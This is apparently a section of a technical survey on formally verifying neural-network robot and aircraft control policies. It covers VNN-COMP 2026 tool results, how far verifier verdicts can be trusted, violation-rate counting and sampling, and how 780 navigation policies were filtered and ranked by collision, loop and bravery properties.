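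Good candidates take more computation to check than bad ones, because a violation needs only one input, which simple search methods often find, whereas a proof has to cover the whole region. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program in the 2026 competition, searches for a violation by following the network's gradient, then tries one proof with linear bounds and never splits. In the main part of the competition it found 1,007 violations, against 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but completed only 544 proofs, against 1,982. On ACAS Xu it found 38 of 47 violations and proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold. A quick search of this kind over the whole pool can therefore remove many unsafe policies before the slower work of proof begins.

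If the engineer wants only to discard unsafe policies, a candidate needs no more queries after its first SAT, so the order of the properties affects the total time. Suppose property A takes one second to check and 20% of candidates fail it, while property B takes 60 seconds and half of them fail. If the failures are unrelated, checking A first takes 1 + 0.8 × 60 = 49 seconds per candidate on average, and checking B first takes 60 + 0.5 × 1 = 60.5 seconds. The fastest order starts with the property that has the lowest ratio of time to failure rate, which the engineer can estimate from a few candidates. On the robot, the single-step collision queries would normally come before the full-turn queries, which use twelve copies of the network. If the engineer stops early, they don't learn how the discarded policies do on the other properties, which can be useful to know if every candidate fails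 something.

The queries don't depend on each other, so twenty machines finish a pool in roughly a twentieth of the time, as long as no single query takes longer than that. Start-up time also adds up. Ladner and colleagues measured 5.6 seconds for α,β-CROWN to start and handle a trivial network. Excluding this overhead, its first ten ACAS Xu queries took between 1.5 and 2.4 seconds each. Restarting the program for every small policy would therefore take up about three quarters of the total time. Loading many candidates in one session avoids most of this.

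### Which tools do best on controllers

Marzari and colleagues compared verifiers on small reinforcement-learning policies for four tasks: aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu), rejoining an aircraft formation, balancing a pole on a cart, and landing a spacecraft. All the networks were fully connected (each node receives input from every node in the previous layer), and the properties required the chosen action to stay the same under sensor noise. Many tools performed similarly on ACAS Xu, but on the other tasks bound propagation increasingly outperformed exact solvers as the number of queries grew. α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl did particularly well. The survey still recommends constraint solvers when the engineer mainly wants counterexamples for debugging.

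The VNN-COMP competition provides a broader comparison. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025) and eleven in 2026. α,β-CROWN came first in 2026 with 2,344 out of 2,400 points. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. PyRAT and NeuralSAT came next, with considerably lower scores. Marabou did not take part.

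Several of the benchmarks concern control. For four of them, the table gives the number of queries that six of the tools solved, along with each tool's wrong answers in the whole main part of the competition:

| Tool | ACAS Xu (186) | Safety certificates (12) | Quadrotor stability (80) | Cruise control (50) | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 186 | 12 | 80 | 50 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 186 | 12 | 80 | 49 | 0 |
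| PyRAT | 186 | 11 | 8 | 49 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 183 | 12 | – | – | 94 |
| NNV | 177 | 5 | 9 | 19 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 92 | 6 | – | – | 14 |

A dash means the results list no solved query. Each ACAS Xu query had a 116-second limit. When Katz and colleagues first ran these queries in 2017, some took days and some never finished.

The quadrotor column shows how much the choice of tool can matter, but it calls for some caution because the α,β-CROWN team contributed that benchmark, and teams may adjust their settings for each benchmark. An engineer with a new pool can best choose a tool by trying two or three on a handful of candidates and every property.

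Tools in the competition have also started to support version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB format. Every benchmark in the main part came with a 2.0 version, and tools fell back on the old format for anything they could not read. Fewer tools support queries with several networks. Four tools scored on a new benchmark of "isomorphic" ACAS Xu networks, and only α,β-CROWN solved all 50 queries.

### Sizes and architectures within reach

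The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. On two small vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters, it solved only 123 of 200 queries. Difficulty depends more on how many nodes can switch between active and inactive within the region, and on how well linear bounds fit the network's other operations. Tiny changes to a picture may switch few nodes even in a huge network. The robot's collision query covers a much wider range of inputs, so a large share of the nodes can switch even in a small network.

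Verifiers can now readily answer queries about single decisions by fully connected ReLU policies with a few hundred hidden nodes and a handful of inputs. ACAS Xu has five inputs and 300 hidden nodes, and three tools solved all its queries. The controllers in Eliyahu and colleagues' study of networked systems were also of moderate size, and an engineer can set limits on their inputs, such as packet loss and delay. Amir, Schapira and Katz say that such systems suit verification because of their moderate size and the limits that can be set on their inputs. Policies that work from camera images are harder to verify because their networks are larger and limits on their inputs are harder to set.

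Transformers and recurrent policies (which remember earlier observations) raise further problems. A transformer's attention mechanism multiplies signals by each other and applies an exponential function, so the network isn't made up of linear pieces and the verifier has to use looser approximations. The competition's transformers have only two or three layers because their designers shrank them to make verification possible.

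A recurrent policy's action depends on its memory as well as on the current observation. Marzari and colleagues point out that most methods unroll the network over a fixed number of steps. A verifier could instead allow any memory content within some range, but then it may return counterexamples with a memory that no real sequence of observations could produce, and an engineer might discard a good policy because of them. Determining which memory contents are possible is an open problem. In a team of agents, each with its own memory, the engineer has to solve it for every policy.

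### Can the engineer trust the verdict?

An engineer can easily check a SAT answer by running the policy on the counterexample, but an UNSAT answer comes with no counterexample to run. If the UNSAT answer is wrong, an unsafe policy can pass unnoticed.

Verifiers make mistakes, but VNN-COMP's count of wrong answers includes missing or invalid counterexamples, which would do little harm in practice because the check exposes them. Agate, an early version of a new tool, had 955 wrong answers, and its developer traced invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that writes them out. α,β-CROWN had one wrong answer, on SoundnessBench, a benchmark that the α,β-CROWN team designed with well-hidden violations to catch unsound verifiers.

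Most benchmarks can't expose a wrong proof, because nobody knows the right answers. The vision-transformer queries are an extreme case, since the designers had removed every query for which they could find a violation. No tool found a violation in the rest, so a program that reported "holds" every time would have received full marks. ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 queries, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and the results can't show whether the extra proofs are correct.

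Troxell and colleagues avoid this problem by constructing networks for which they can prove the answer mathematically. They tested five leading verifiers and found several problems with numerical tolerances and one programming bug. All the properties they construct hold, so their tests reveal false alarms and failed proofs. Catching a verifier that certifies an unsafe network requires tests with known violations, as in SoundnessBench and half of the SAT ReLU queries.

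Some tools also report "holds" without a proof. SobolBox samples the network and searches for extreme outputs, and its developer describes its UNSAT ("holds") answers as "high-confidence but unsound". It gave only two wrong answers in the competition, so a tool can have a good record without proving its answers. NNV can switch to a statistical method for large networks. An engineer who wants a guarantee needs to check which method produced the verdict.

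Rounding makes borderline queries unclear even when the verifiers have no bugs. Of the 50 queries in the cruise-control benchmark, α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 34 and violations for 16, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 violations. At least one query therefore received both answers, yet no tool lost points. This is probably because of a new rule under which a counterexample that misses the unsafe outputs by no more than 0.0001 earns points but doesn't count as evidence against another tool's proof.

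Rounding in the deployed policy can also undermine a proof, as *No Soundness in the Real World* shows with simple examples. In the usual double-precision arithmetic, working from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input. The paper presents networks that detect the order or precision of the calculation and change their behaviour accordingly, and all the verifiers it tested were vulnerable.

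Those networks were deliberate sabotage, and an engineer who trains the pool has less to fear. In a small policy with moderate weights, rounding errors are tiny and matter only when two actions have almost the same score. The engineer can guard against this with a slack margin in the opposite direction to the one in the robot study:

y₀ > y₁ − δ and y₀ > y₂ − δ

This query also counts it as a violation when FORWARD trails the top score by less than δ. UNSAT therefore means that, at every input in the region, LEFT or RIGHT scores at least δ higher than FORWARD. If rounding changes each score by less than half of δ, the real policy can't choose FORWARD. A δ of 0.001 would usually be ample for a small network, though the margin makes the property a little harder to prove.

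Checking the network's code directly, including its rounded arithmetic, would be more thorough but is not yet practical. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports tests of general software verifiers on 912 such tasks. After 900 seconds per task, most results were inconclusive, and 3% of all verdicts were wrong.

Verifiers could guard against bugs better by printing a proof that a much simpler program can check. For the example at the start of this section, the proof would be the split at x = 0 and a short calculation for each half. On the right, y > 1.5, y = x and x ≤ 1 give 1 > 1.5, which is impossible. The calculation on the left is the same, with −x in place of x. The checker only needs to confirm that the two halves cover the whole range and that the arithmetic is right. Real proofs have the same form but may contain thousands of cases. Ladner and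 colleagues name proofs of UNSAT as a long-term goal for VNN-COMP, which doesn't require them yet.

Until such proofs are common, an engineer can run the few surviving candidates through a second verifier, which adds little to the computation for the whole pool. The two verifiers should share as little code as possible. SuperSimple, for example, uses the same bound-propagation library as α,β-CROWN, so a bug in that library could make both give the same wrong answer.

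## Turning verdicts into a choice

The verifier's results form a table with one row per candidate policy, one column per property, and UNSAT, SAT or "undecided" in each cell. The engineer then needs a rule for picking a policy from the table. Amir and colleagues dropped every policy that violated any of their six properties, then ranked the rest by the shortest distance from an obstacle at which each would still drive forward.

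### Filter first, then rank

The engineer first decides which properties are mandatory. These describe faults that good performance elsewhere can't make up for, such as driving into an obstacle. A candidate stays in the pool only if the verifier returns UNSAT for every mandatory property. The engineer then ranks the remaining candidates by a single number, which can be their simulated return, a score computed with the verifier or, in the variant without written properties, how closely their outputs agree.

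A small example shows the rule at work. Let x be the distance in metres to an obstacle straight ahead, and let g, between 0 and 1, be the pull of the target. Each policy computes a number m, the lead of FORWARD over the better of the two turns, and the robot drives forward when m is above 0. The property requires m ≤ 0 for every x from 0.135 to 0.185 and every g. There are three candidates:

A: m = 2·ReLU(x − 0.1) − 0.5 + 0.2g

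B: m = 2·ReLU(x − 0.1) − 0.5 + 0.6·ReLU(g − 0.2)

C: m = 2·ReLU(x − 0.1) − 1.2 + 0.2g

For all three policies, m never falls as x or g rises, so its largest value in the region occurs at x = 0.185 and g = 1. For A, the largest value is 0.17 − 0.5 + 0.2 = −0.13. The same calculation gives 0.15 for B and −0.83 for C. Setting g to 1 and solving m = 0 for x gives the distance beyond which each policy can drive forward.

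| Policy | Largest m in the region | Verdict | Can drive forward beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.13 | UNSAT | 0.25 m |
| B | 0.15 | SAT | 0.11 m |
| C | −0.83 | UNSAT | 0.60 m |

The filter removes B, leaving A and C. A drives forward with much less free space than C does, so the engineer chooses A. Its last step towards an obstacle starts just above 0.25 m away and covers 5 cm, so it ends just above 0.20 m away, still outside the danger zone.

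If the engineer had ranked the policies without filtering them, B would have come first, because it can drive forward at any distance the lidar can report. Combining safety and performance in one weighted score carries a similar risk, because an unsafe policy can still come first if it performs well enough.

The choice of policy also depends on the score. The safety margin m, like the slack margin, depends on the scale of a network's outputs. An engineer who chose the policy with the largest m would take C, at 0.83. Dividing C's outputs by ten would reduce its m to 0.083, below A's 0.13, without changing the robot's behaviour. A distance in metres doesn't depend on output scale, so it allows a fair comparison between policies from different training algorithms.

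Ranking the survivors by simulated return requires no further queries and works well if their returns clearly differ. Often they don't, because the engineer has already removed candidates with low returns. Over 100 test episodes, a success rate of 97% has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, so a one-point lead over another survivor could easily be due to chance.

### Bravery, and the policy that never drives forward

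A fourth candidate, D, with m = −1 for every input, would always turn. It would pass every collision check, since each check searches for an input at which the policy chooses FORWARD, and it would have the widest safety margin of the four. Collision properties limit what a policy may do near obstacles but don't require it to do anything useful, so more cautious policies pass more easily.

D's return would reveal its fault, and so would the loop queries, because a robot that never drives forward must turn on the spot forever. Both tests are less effective at exposing C, which drives normally in open space. If the target is 30 cm in front of a wall and C approaches head-on, it stops 30 cm short of the target. This would hardly show in a simulator with few targets near walls. Amir and colleagues point out that such over-conservative policies can succeed much less often when obstacles are close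 to the target.

They measured this trait with a bravery score, the inverse of the shortest distance at which the policy will drive forward. A scores 1/0.25 = 4 and C scores 1/0.6, or about 1.7. D never drives forward at any distance, so it can reasonably score 0.

The verifier can find the shortest distance by binary search. In each query, the engineer lets x range from 0.18 to some limit d, sets the other readings so that the robot can safely drive forward, and has the verifier look for an input at which FORWARD wins. If one exists for a given d, it also exists for every larger d, because the larger range contains the smaller one. Each answer therefore halves the range in which the shortest distance can lie. For A, the search runs as follows:

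| Query | d | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.590 | SAT |
| 2 | 0.385 | SAT |
| 3 | 0.2825 | SAT |
| 4 | 0.231 | UNSAT |
| 5 | 0.257 | SAT |
| 6 | 0.244 | UNSAT |
| 7 | 0.2505 | SAT |

The distance lies between 0.244 and 0.2505 metres. Amir and colleagues searched from 0.18 to 1 metre with a precision of 1 cm. Seven queries are enough for this, since six halvings of the range leave 1.3 cm and seven leave 0.6 cm. They scored every policy in their pool, and almost all searches finished within minutes. An engineer who only wants to choose a policy can skip most of this work by scoring only the survivors. The robot study had two.

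The score reflects only the shortest distance at which a policy ever drives forward. A policy that drives forward at 0.3 m for one odd combination of readings, and otherwise only with at least 0.9 m of free space, scores the same as one that always drives forward from 0.3 m. The engineer can tell them apart with the opposite query, in which the verifier searches for an input where the policy does not drive forward, with the target straight ahead and x between d and 1. The smallest d that gives UNSAT is the distance from which the policy always drives forward. In the example, where g can take any value, this is just above 0.35 m for A and just above 0.70 m for C, so the order stays the same.

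### What to do with undecided answers

In the robot study, 9.6% of the queries reached the 12-hour time limit, all of them twelve-step loop queries. Amir and colleagues don't state how their filter treated these timeouts. The timeouts could not have affected the rejections, since each rejected policy had at least one proven violation. A timeout would matter for a policy that passed the filter, because proofs for five queries and a timeout on the sixth are weaker evidence than proofs for all six.

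The strictest rule is to reject any candidate with an undecided answer on a mandatory property. Only this rule ensures that every remaining candidate has a proof for every mandatory property, and losing some good policies is acceptable when the pool is large. But the rule favours policies that are easy to verify, which aren't necessarily the safest. More than half of the twelve-step queries on the DDQN policies ended without a verdict, compared with 13% for PPO. A strict rule would therefore have rejected DDQN policies much more often, whether or not they had the fault.

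Leaving undecided queries out of the count can also mislead. Amir and colleagues left them out when they compared the training algorithms, and reported that 44.8% of the DDQN policies entered full-turn loops. The share of violated queries could be anywhere from about 22% to 73%, depending on how the undecided ones would have turned out.

If few candidates are left, it makes more sense to retry. The engineer can raise the time limit, use a verifier with a different method, or split the input region and check each part separately. Splitting also yields partial results. If the verifier proves 15 of 16 equal parts safe, only one sixteenth of the region remains in doubt, and the engineer knows which readings it contains.

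Random testing can limit how bad an undecided candidate might be. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, use a statistical result that Wilks published in 1942. If n random inputs from a region all turn out safe, then with confidence 1 − δ at least a share R of the region is safe, provided that

n ≥ ln δ / ln R

Sampling requires 1,379 inputs to give 99.9% confidence that violations fill at most 0.5% of the region, and a small network processes that many almost instantly. Lowering the limit to one millionth of the region requires 6.9 million inputs, and no number of samples can lower it to zero. A targeted search that finds no violations doesn't prove that there are none, either. In the robot study, a gradient attack missed about a third of the collision violations that the verifier found.

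An engineer may still accept a candidate with an undecided answer if the property is desirable but not mandatory, or if another safeguard covers the risk. For example, a full-turn loop is easy to detect while the robot is running, so a simple rule can take over after twelve turns in the same direction without a step forward. The record should then list the property as unproven and name the rule, so that nobody later removes the rule because they think the property was proven.

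### A graded score for when every candidate fails

A strict filter can reject most or all of the candidates. One of the standard ACAS Xu properties, which forbids "clear of conflict" from scoring highest when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, fails on 34 of the 45 networks. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, point out that if every candidate fails, SAT and UNSAT verdicts cannot rank them, because a policy with one bad input gets the same verdict as one that fails almost everywhere.

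The violation rate separates such candidates. It is the share of a property's input region on which the policy violates that property. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (2020) introduced it to compare trained models with similar total reward, two years before the robot study. With several properties, the preprint averages their rates. This weights all faults equally, so an engineer who cares more about collisions than detours has to weight the rates differently or compare them one property at a time.

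At x = 0.185, policy B drives forward when g is in the top quarter of its range, above 0.75. At x = 0.135, it does so when g is in the top twelfth, above about 0.917. The limit on g changes linearly between these two positions, so B's violation rate is the average of 1/4 and 1/12, which is 1/6, or about 16.7%.

A real network has no such simple boundary. The exact method of Marzari, Corsi and colleagues uses an ordinary verifier and puts two queries to it for each box of inputs:

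1. The verifier searches the box for a violation. If there is none, the whole box is safe.
2. Otherwise, it searches for an input that satisfies the property. If there is none, the whole box is unsafe.
3. If the box contains both kinds of input, the program cuts it in half and starts again with each half.

At the end, the program adds up the sizes of the unsafe boxes. For B, cutting the range of g at 0.5 and then at 0.75 produces two safe boxes that make up three quarters of the region. Cutting the remaining quarter into four equal boxes gives one that is wholly unsafe and three that are mixed. Each of the four is 6.25% of the region, so after five cuts the violation rate is guaranteed to be between 6.25% and 25%. An engineer who stops early still has these limits, which may be enough to rank B below another candidate.

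Computing the exact value from these limits can take extremely long. Deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete, and Marzari, Corsi and colleagues prove that counting violations is #P-complete. #P is the class of problems about counting solutions, and its hardest members are believed to be harder than NP-complete problems. In their tests, the exact method took more than three hours for each network with two inputs and 64 hidden nodes, and with five inputs it had not finished after 24 hours. Tools have improved since then, and Marzari's 2026 thesis has a section on speeding up exact counting with better bounds and parallel computing, but exact counting is still impractical in the worst case.

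### Estimating the rate

CountingProVe, the approximate method in the same paper, avoids most of the cutting by keeping only one side of each cut, chosen with equal probability. It looks for cuts that leave about half of the known violations on each side, and stops when the remaining region is small enough to count exactly. After s cuts, each violating input has a 1 in 2ˢ chance of remaining. The final count times 2ˢ is therefore correct on average, even if the cuts were uneven.

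The program divides the result of each run by a small safety factor and takes the lowest value from many runs as the lower limit. With the published settings of 350 runs and a factor of 2^0.02, this limit has a less than 1% chance of being too high. The program finds the upper limit by applying the same procedure to safe inputs. For one two-input network with an exact rate of 20.78%, CountingProVe returned a range of 19.7% to 22.6% in 42 minutes, while the exact count took 234 minutes.

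Marzari and colleagues name model selection as the first use for such counts, but their own results for five ACAS Xu networks would not support a choice:

| Network | Violation rate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.45% to 5.01% | 246 min |
| 2.3 | 1.23% to 4.21% | 241 min |
| 2.4 | 0.74% to 3.43% | 243 min |
| 2.5 | 1.67% to 4.10% | 240 min |
| 2.7 | 2.35% to 5.22% | 240 min |

Every range overlaps with every other, so after about 20 hours of computing, the engineer can't say with confidence that any of the five is safer than another.

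Plain random sampling does better here. To estimate the rate to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, it takes

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

random inputs. For one percentage point either way and 99% confidence, N is about 26,500, which a network of this size can process in about a second. The 2020 preprint argues that ordinary sampling gives very imprecise results in high-dimensional spaces, but the number of inputs to the network doesn't appear in the formula. Sampling does fail when violations are very rare. If one input in 100,000 is unsafe, 26,500 samples will probably contain none, and the policy will look perfect. The verifier's SAT answer guards against this mistake, so the two methods complement each other: the verifier establishes whether a candidate fails at all, and sampling shows roughly how much of the region is affected.

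More recent work uses sampling where exact methods have little to offer. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the share of memory contents with which a recurrent policy violates a property. It uses a trained classifier to separate memory contents that real histories can produce from those they can't, a distinction that earlier methods had difficulty making. In the paper's example, keeping the error within five percentage points with 99.9% confidence takes a little over 10,000 samples to test the classifier and the same number to test the policy. The result depends on the classifier's accuracy, which is assumed to be 99% in the example.

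### Finding where a policy fails

Two policies with the same 2% violation rate may call for different decisions. If a policy's failures all lie in one compact block of readings, the engineer can cover them with a simple rule or collect extra training data there, but neither is easy if the failures are scattered across the whole region. Several tools therefore return a list of boxes or similar shapes that together contain most of the inputs with a given outcome.

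*PREMAP* (2024) describes a tool that works with linear bounds like those of α,β-CROWN. It repeatedly splits the region and tightens the bounds, and the engineer can stop it at any time and use the shapes it has found so far. Every input in those shapes provably has the outcome in question. ε-ProVe gives up this certainty for speed and checks its boxes by sampling. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) tested this by running an exact counter, ProVe, on 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had reported as safe, and only two contained any violations.

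RF-ProVe, the method in the 2025 paper by Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, trains many small decision trees on 20,000 random inputs to predict the network's behaviour. Each tree divides the region into boxes. The program keeps the boxes that seem to contain only the outcome in question, tests each with up to 1,379 new samples, and discards a box if any sample has a different outcome. Without these tests, the share of wrongly included inputs rose from 0.3% to about 3.5% on two of the three control tasks.

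The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues compares the tools on policies for aircraft collision avoidance (VCAS), balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft, and rejoining an aircraft formation. Coverage is the share of the relevant inputs that a tool found, and error is the share of its result that doesn't belong there. Each cell gives coverage, error and time:

| Tool | VCAS | Pole | Landing | Formation |
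|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100%, 0%, 6,352 s | – | – | – |
| PREMAP | 90.8%, 0%, 12.8 s | 75.5%, 0%, 32.4 s | 75.1%, 0%, 85.4 s | 78.7%, 0%, 656 s |
| ε-ProVe | 90.5%, 0.02%, 0.65 s | 76.5%, 0.27%, 2 s | 76.5%, 0.5%, 12.2 s | 85.0%, 0.3%, 260 s |
| RF-ProVe | 90.5%, 0.06%, 0.3 s | 76.8%, 0.3%, 4.5 s | 75.6%, 0.3%, 59 s | 90.1%, 0.3%, 66 s |

The coverage figures come from the 2025 paper, which set a target of 90% for VCAS and the formation task and 75% for the other two. Most of the values therefore show the coverage at which a tool was allowed to stop, not the most it could have reached. Coverage distinguishes the tools only on the formation task, where PREMAP and ε-ProVe both missed the target. On the pole and landing tasks, ε-ProVe was faster than RF-ProVe. The survey describes the figures as coverage of unsafe inputs, but the experiments searched for inputs at which the policy chooses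 a particular action, whether or not that action is dangerous. The computation is the same in both cases.

RF-ProVe's main advantage is that its results are short enough to read. For the formation task, it returned 136 boxes, compared with 1,002 shapes from PREMAP and 4,929 boxes from ε-ProVe, which then ran into memory problems. None of these lists is needed just to rank controllers. To calculate coverage, Marzari and colleagues first needed the size of the full set of relevant inputs, which they estimated from 10,000 random samples.

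### Volume is not frequency

In their counting paper, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues interpret the violation rate as the probability that the policy violates the property. This is correct if every input in the region is equally likely, but a robot's observations are never spread so evenly. B's violation rate is 16.7% whatever inputs the robot meets, but B fails only when g, the pull of the target, is above 0.75. If the robot meets obstacles only when g is below 0.75, B never fails in practice. If g is always above 0.75 and the inputs are otherwise evenly spread, B fails two times out of three.

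With more inputs, the gap can become enormous. Suppose the Turtlebot faces a chair leg on an open floor. The reading straight ahead is short, and the other six are all above 0.9. In the forward-collision query, those six readings range from 0.2 to 1, so the probability that all six exceed 0.9 at a random point in the region is (0.1/0.8)⁶, or 1 in 262,144. A policy that drove into every chair leg on an open floor but made no other mistakes would have a violation rate of about 0.0004%. It would rank ahead of a policy that fails on 1% of the region, even if that 1% consisted of combinations of readings that no real room produces.

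The survey distinguishes between the size of an unsafe region and its probability mass, or how likely the policy is to encounter it. The engineer can estimate the probability mass by recording observations during simulation, picking out those that fall within the property's region, and calculating the share on which the policy fails. But this largely repeats the simulation. It gives no weight to situations that never occurred there, and rare situations were the reason for using a verifier.

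A compromise is to draw a small box around each recorded observation and measure the violation rate inside it. Common situations then count for more, and the boxes cover nearby inputs that the simulator never produced. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023) does something similar during training. When the agent's current state falls within the region of a property, the program samples points to estimate how often the policy would act unsafely there, and uses the estimate as a cost. Nobody appears to have tested such a weighting for choosing between finished policies.

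The engineer would also have to decide which policies' observations to use. A cautious policy rarely comes near an obstacle, so its recordings may contain few relevant cases. Pooling the recordings of all candidates gives each the same test, but ignores that some policies come near obstacles less often. This choice doesn't affect a candidate with an UNSAT verdict, because its violation rate is zero however the observations are distributed within the region.

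## Choosing among 780 navigation policies for a wheeled robot

Amir and colleagues published their robot study in May 2022, and TACAS, which covers tools for checking software and other systems, accepted it for its 2023 conference. They used a verifier to filter 780 policies that had all done well in simulation, and it found at least one fault in 778 of them.

### The pool

The robot had to reach a target in an arena with obstacles, without a map. Each policy had nine inputs, two hidden layers of 16 nodes and three outputs. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, 2023), a doctoral thesis by one of the study's authors, explains the small size. Earlier work on the same task had used 64 hidden nodes. The team tried several sizes and chose 32 in total because these networks did about as well and took less time to verify. Engineers who plan to verify their candidates could make the same comparison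 before training a large pool.

The policies trained in a simulator built on Unity3D, a game engine. With dₜ as the distance to the target after step t, the reward for each step was

rₜ = 3(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) − 0.001

The robot also received +1 on reaching the target and −1 on hitting an obstacle. Over an episode of T steps, all the distances cancel except the first and the last:

total reward = 3(d₀ − d_T) − 0.001T ± 1

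The route therefore affects the total reward only through the number of steps. A detour of 50 steps lowers the total by 0.05, while colliding instead of reaching the target lowers it by at least 2. Two policies can have almost the same simulated return even if one drives much more directly than the other. Turning on the spot lowers the total by only 0.001 per step, so a policy stuck in an endless loop mainly loses the reward for reaching the target.

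For each of the three algorithms (DDQN, Reinforce and PPO), the pool contained policies from 52 random seeds, with five checkpoints per seed. Amir and colleagues kept only policies that had reached the target without a collision in at least 96% of episodes during training. PPO generally got to a high success rate first, but all three algorithms produced enough good policies. The 780 candidates came from only 156 training runs, so each one is an earlier or later version of four others.

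### What the verifier found

Checking six properties for each of 780 policies required 4,680 queries. Amir and colleagues ran them with Marabou on a cluster of desktop computers, with a limit of 12 hours and 2 GB of memory per query. Each cell below lists, in order, how many of the 260 policies violated the property, how many satisfied it, and how many queries ended without an answer.

| Property | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
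|---|---|---|---|
| Left collision | 259 / 1 / 0 | 255 / 5 / 0 | 196 / 64 / 0 |
| Forward collision | 248 / 12 / 0 | 254 / 6 / 0 | 197 / 63 / 0 |
| Right collision | 258 / 2 / 0 | 252 / 8 / 0 | 207 / 53 / 0 |
| Alternating loop | 260 / 0 / 0 | 145 / 115 / 0 | 214 / 45 / 1 |
| Full left turn | 56 / 77 / 127 | 5 / 185 / 70 | 26 / 198 / 36 |
| Full right turn | 56 / 61 / 143 | 120 / 97 / 43 | 30 / 198 / 32 |

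The collision properties alone eliminated 752 policies: all 260 from DDQN, 256 from Reinforce and 236 from PPO. If Amir and colleagues had left out the two side-collision queries and checked only for obstacles straight ahead, 81 policies would have passed instead of 28.

Policies that passed one collision check tended to pass the others. Roughly a quarter of the PPO policies passed the left check, a similar share passed the forward check, and a fifth passed the right check. If the results had been independent, about three PPO policies would have passed all three checks, but 24 did. Some training runs apparently produced general caution near obstacles, which helped several of their checkpoints pass more than one check.

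The loop properties eliminated 26 of the remaining 28 policies, including all four trained with Reinforce, and left two trained with PPO. The alternating loop probably accounts for most of the eliminations. All the DDQN policies had it, as did 82% of the PPO policies and 56% of the Reinforce policies. At that 82% rate, only about four of the 24 PPO policies that passed the collision checks would have lacked it.

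An engineer might reasonably treat the loops as less serious than the collisions. A robot that can detect and break a loop while it runs could use any of the 28 collision-free policies, which would leave far more candidates to rank by other measures.

The collision queries usually took seconds and the alternating-loop queries minutes, but the twelve-step queries for full turns usually ran for a few hours. The 12-hour time limit ended 9.6% of all queries. These were all twelve-step queries, about 450 (29%) of the 1,560 of that kind, and they used about 5,400 hours of computing without producing a result. Two more queries failed because of internal errors in Marabou.

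Amir and colleagues needed the whole table to compare the training algorithms. If they had only wanted to choose a policy, they could have run the collision checks first, leaving at most 56 twelve-step queries. Running the alternating-loop check next would have left even fewer.

### How common the full-turn loops are

According to Amir and colleagues, 44.8% of the DDQN policies entered full-turn loops, compared with 30.7% for Reinforce and 12.4% for PPO. These rates combine the left-turn and right-turn queries and leave out those without an answer. The lowest possible rate assumes that every missing answer would have been UNSAT, and the highest that every one would have been SAT:

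| Algorithm | Reported rate | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 44.8% | 21.5% | 73.5% |
| Reinforce | 30.7% | 24.0% | 45.8% |
| PPO | 12.4% | 10.8% | 23.8% |

At most 124 PPO queries could be violations, while at least 125 Reinforce queries are, so PPO has a lower violation rate than Reinforce whatever the missing answers would have been, though possibly by only one query. DDQN could have the highest rate of the three, or a lower rate than Reinforce if nearly all its missing answers were UNSAT.

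The reported figures are also shares of queries, although the paper presents them as shares of policies. A policy that fails either of its two queries can get stuck. Of the 260 Reinforce policies, 120 violated the right-turn property, so at least 46% could circle forever, well above the reported 30.7%.

Of Reinforce's violations, 96% were on the right-turn query, while the other two algorithms had no such bias. A strong tendency to turn right would also explain why Reinforce did best on the alternating loop, since a policy that nearly always turns right rarely alternates. An engineer who had checked only for alternating loops would have preferred Reinforce to PPO and missed the full right turns that at least 46% of the Reinforce policies can get stuck in.

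PPO did best overall, but Amir and colleagues caution that this means its policies are more robust in unusual situations, not that they necessarily perform better. The comparison also depends on the slack margins, which they set separately for each algorithm. It covers only one task and one network size, so it is weak evidence for choosing PPO for other tasks or network sizes.

### The two survivors

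The bravery search found a clear difference between the two remaining policies. One could drive forward with an obstacle slightly over 0.42 m ahead. The other never drove forward when the obstacle was closer than 0.88 m, about five times the length of the robot. The lidar has a range of one metre, so the second policy avoids approaching almost anything it can detect straight ahead.

If a target is half a metre in front of a wall, the cautious policy would stop at least 33 cm short of it on a head-on approach, while the braver policy may be able to reach it. A 5 cm step towards an obstacle 0.42 m away leaves the robot 0.37 m from it, twice the distance at which the collision query treats an obstacle as dangerous. Amir and colleagues therefore favour the braver policy, which should also take shorter routes and use less energy.

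Only two candidates were left, so the study hardly tests how well the ranking works. Corsi recommends comparing the policies that passed verification in another round of practical tests of their behaviour, to find the best one.

Two of the 260 PPO policies survived, or 0.8%. At that rate, a pool of 50 PPO policies would have about a one-in-three chance of containing a survivor, and a 90% chance would require about 300 policies. These estimates are rough because the two survivors came from at most two training runs, and the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

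### Properties that a policy learns and then loses

Amir and colleagues used the five checkpoints per seed to examine whether a policy keeps a property once it has learned it. They looked at the two full-turn properties and counted a family of five checkpoints as unstable if one checkpoint satisfied a property and a later one violated it. They found 21 such cases for DDQN, 10 for Reinforce and 1 for PPO.

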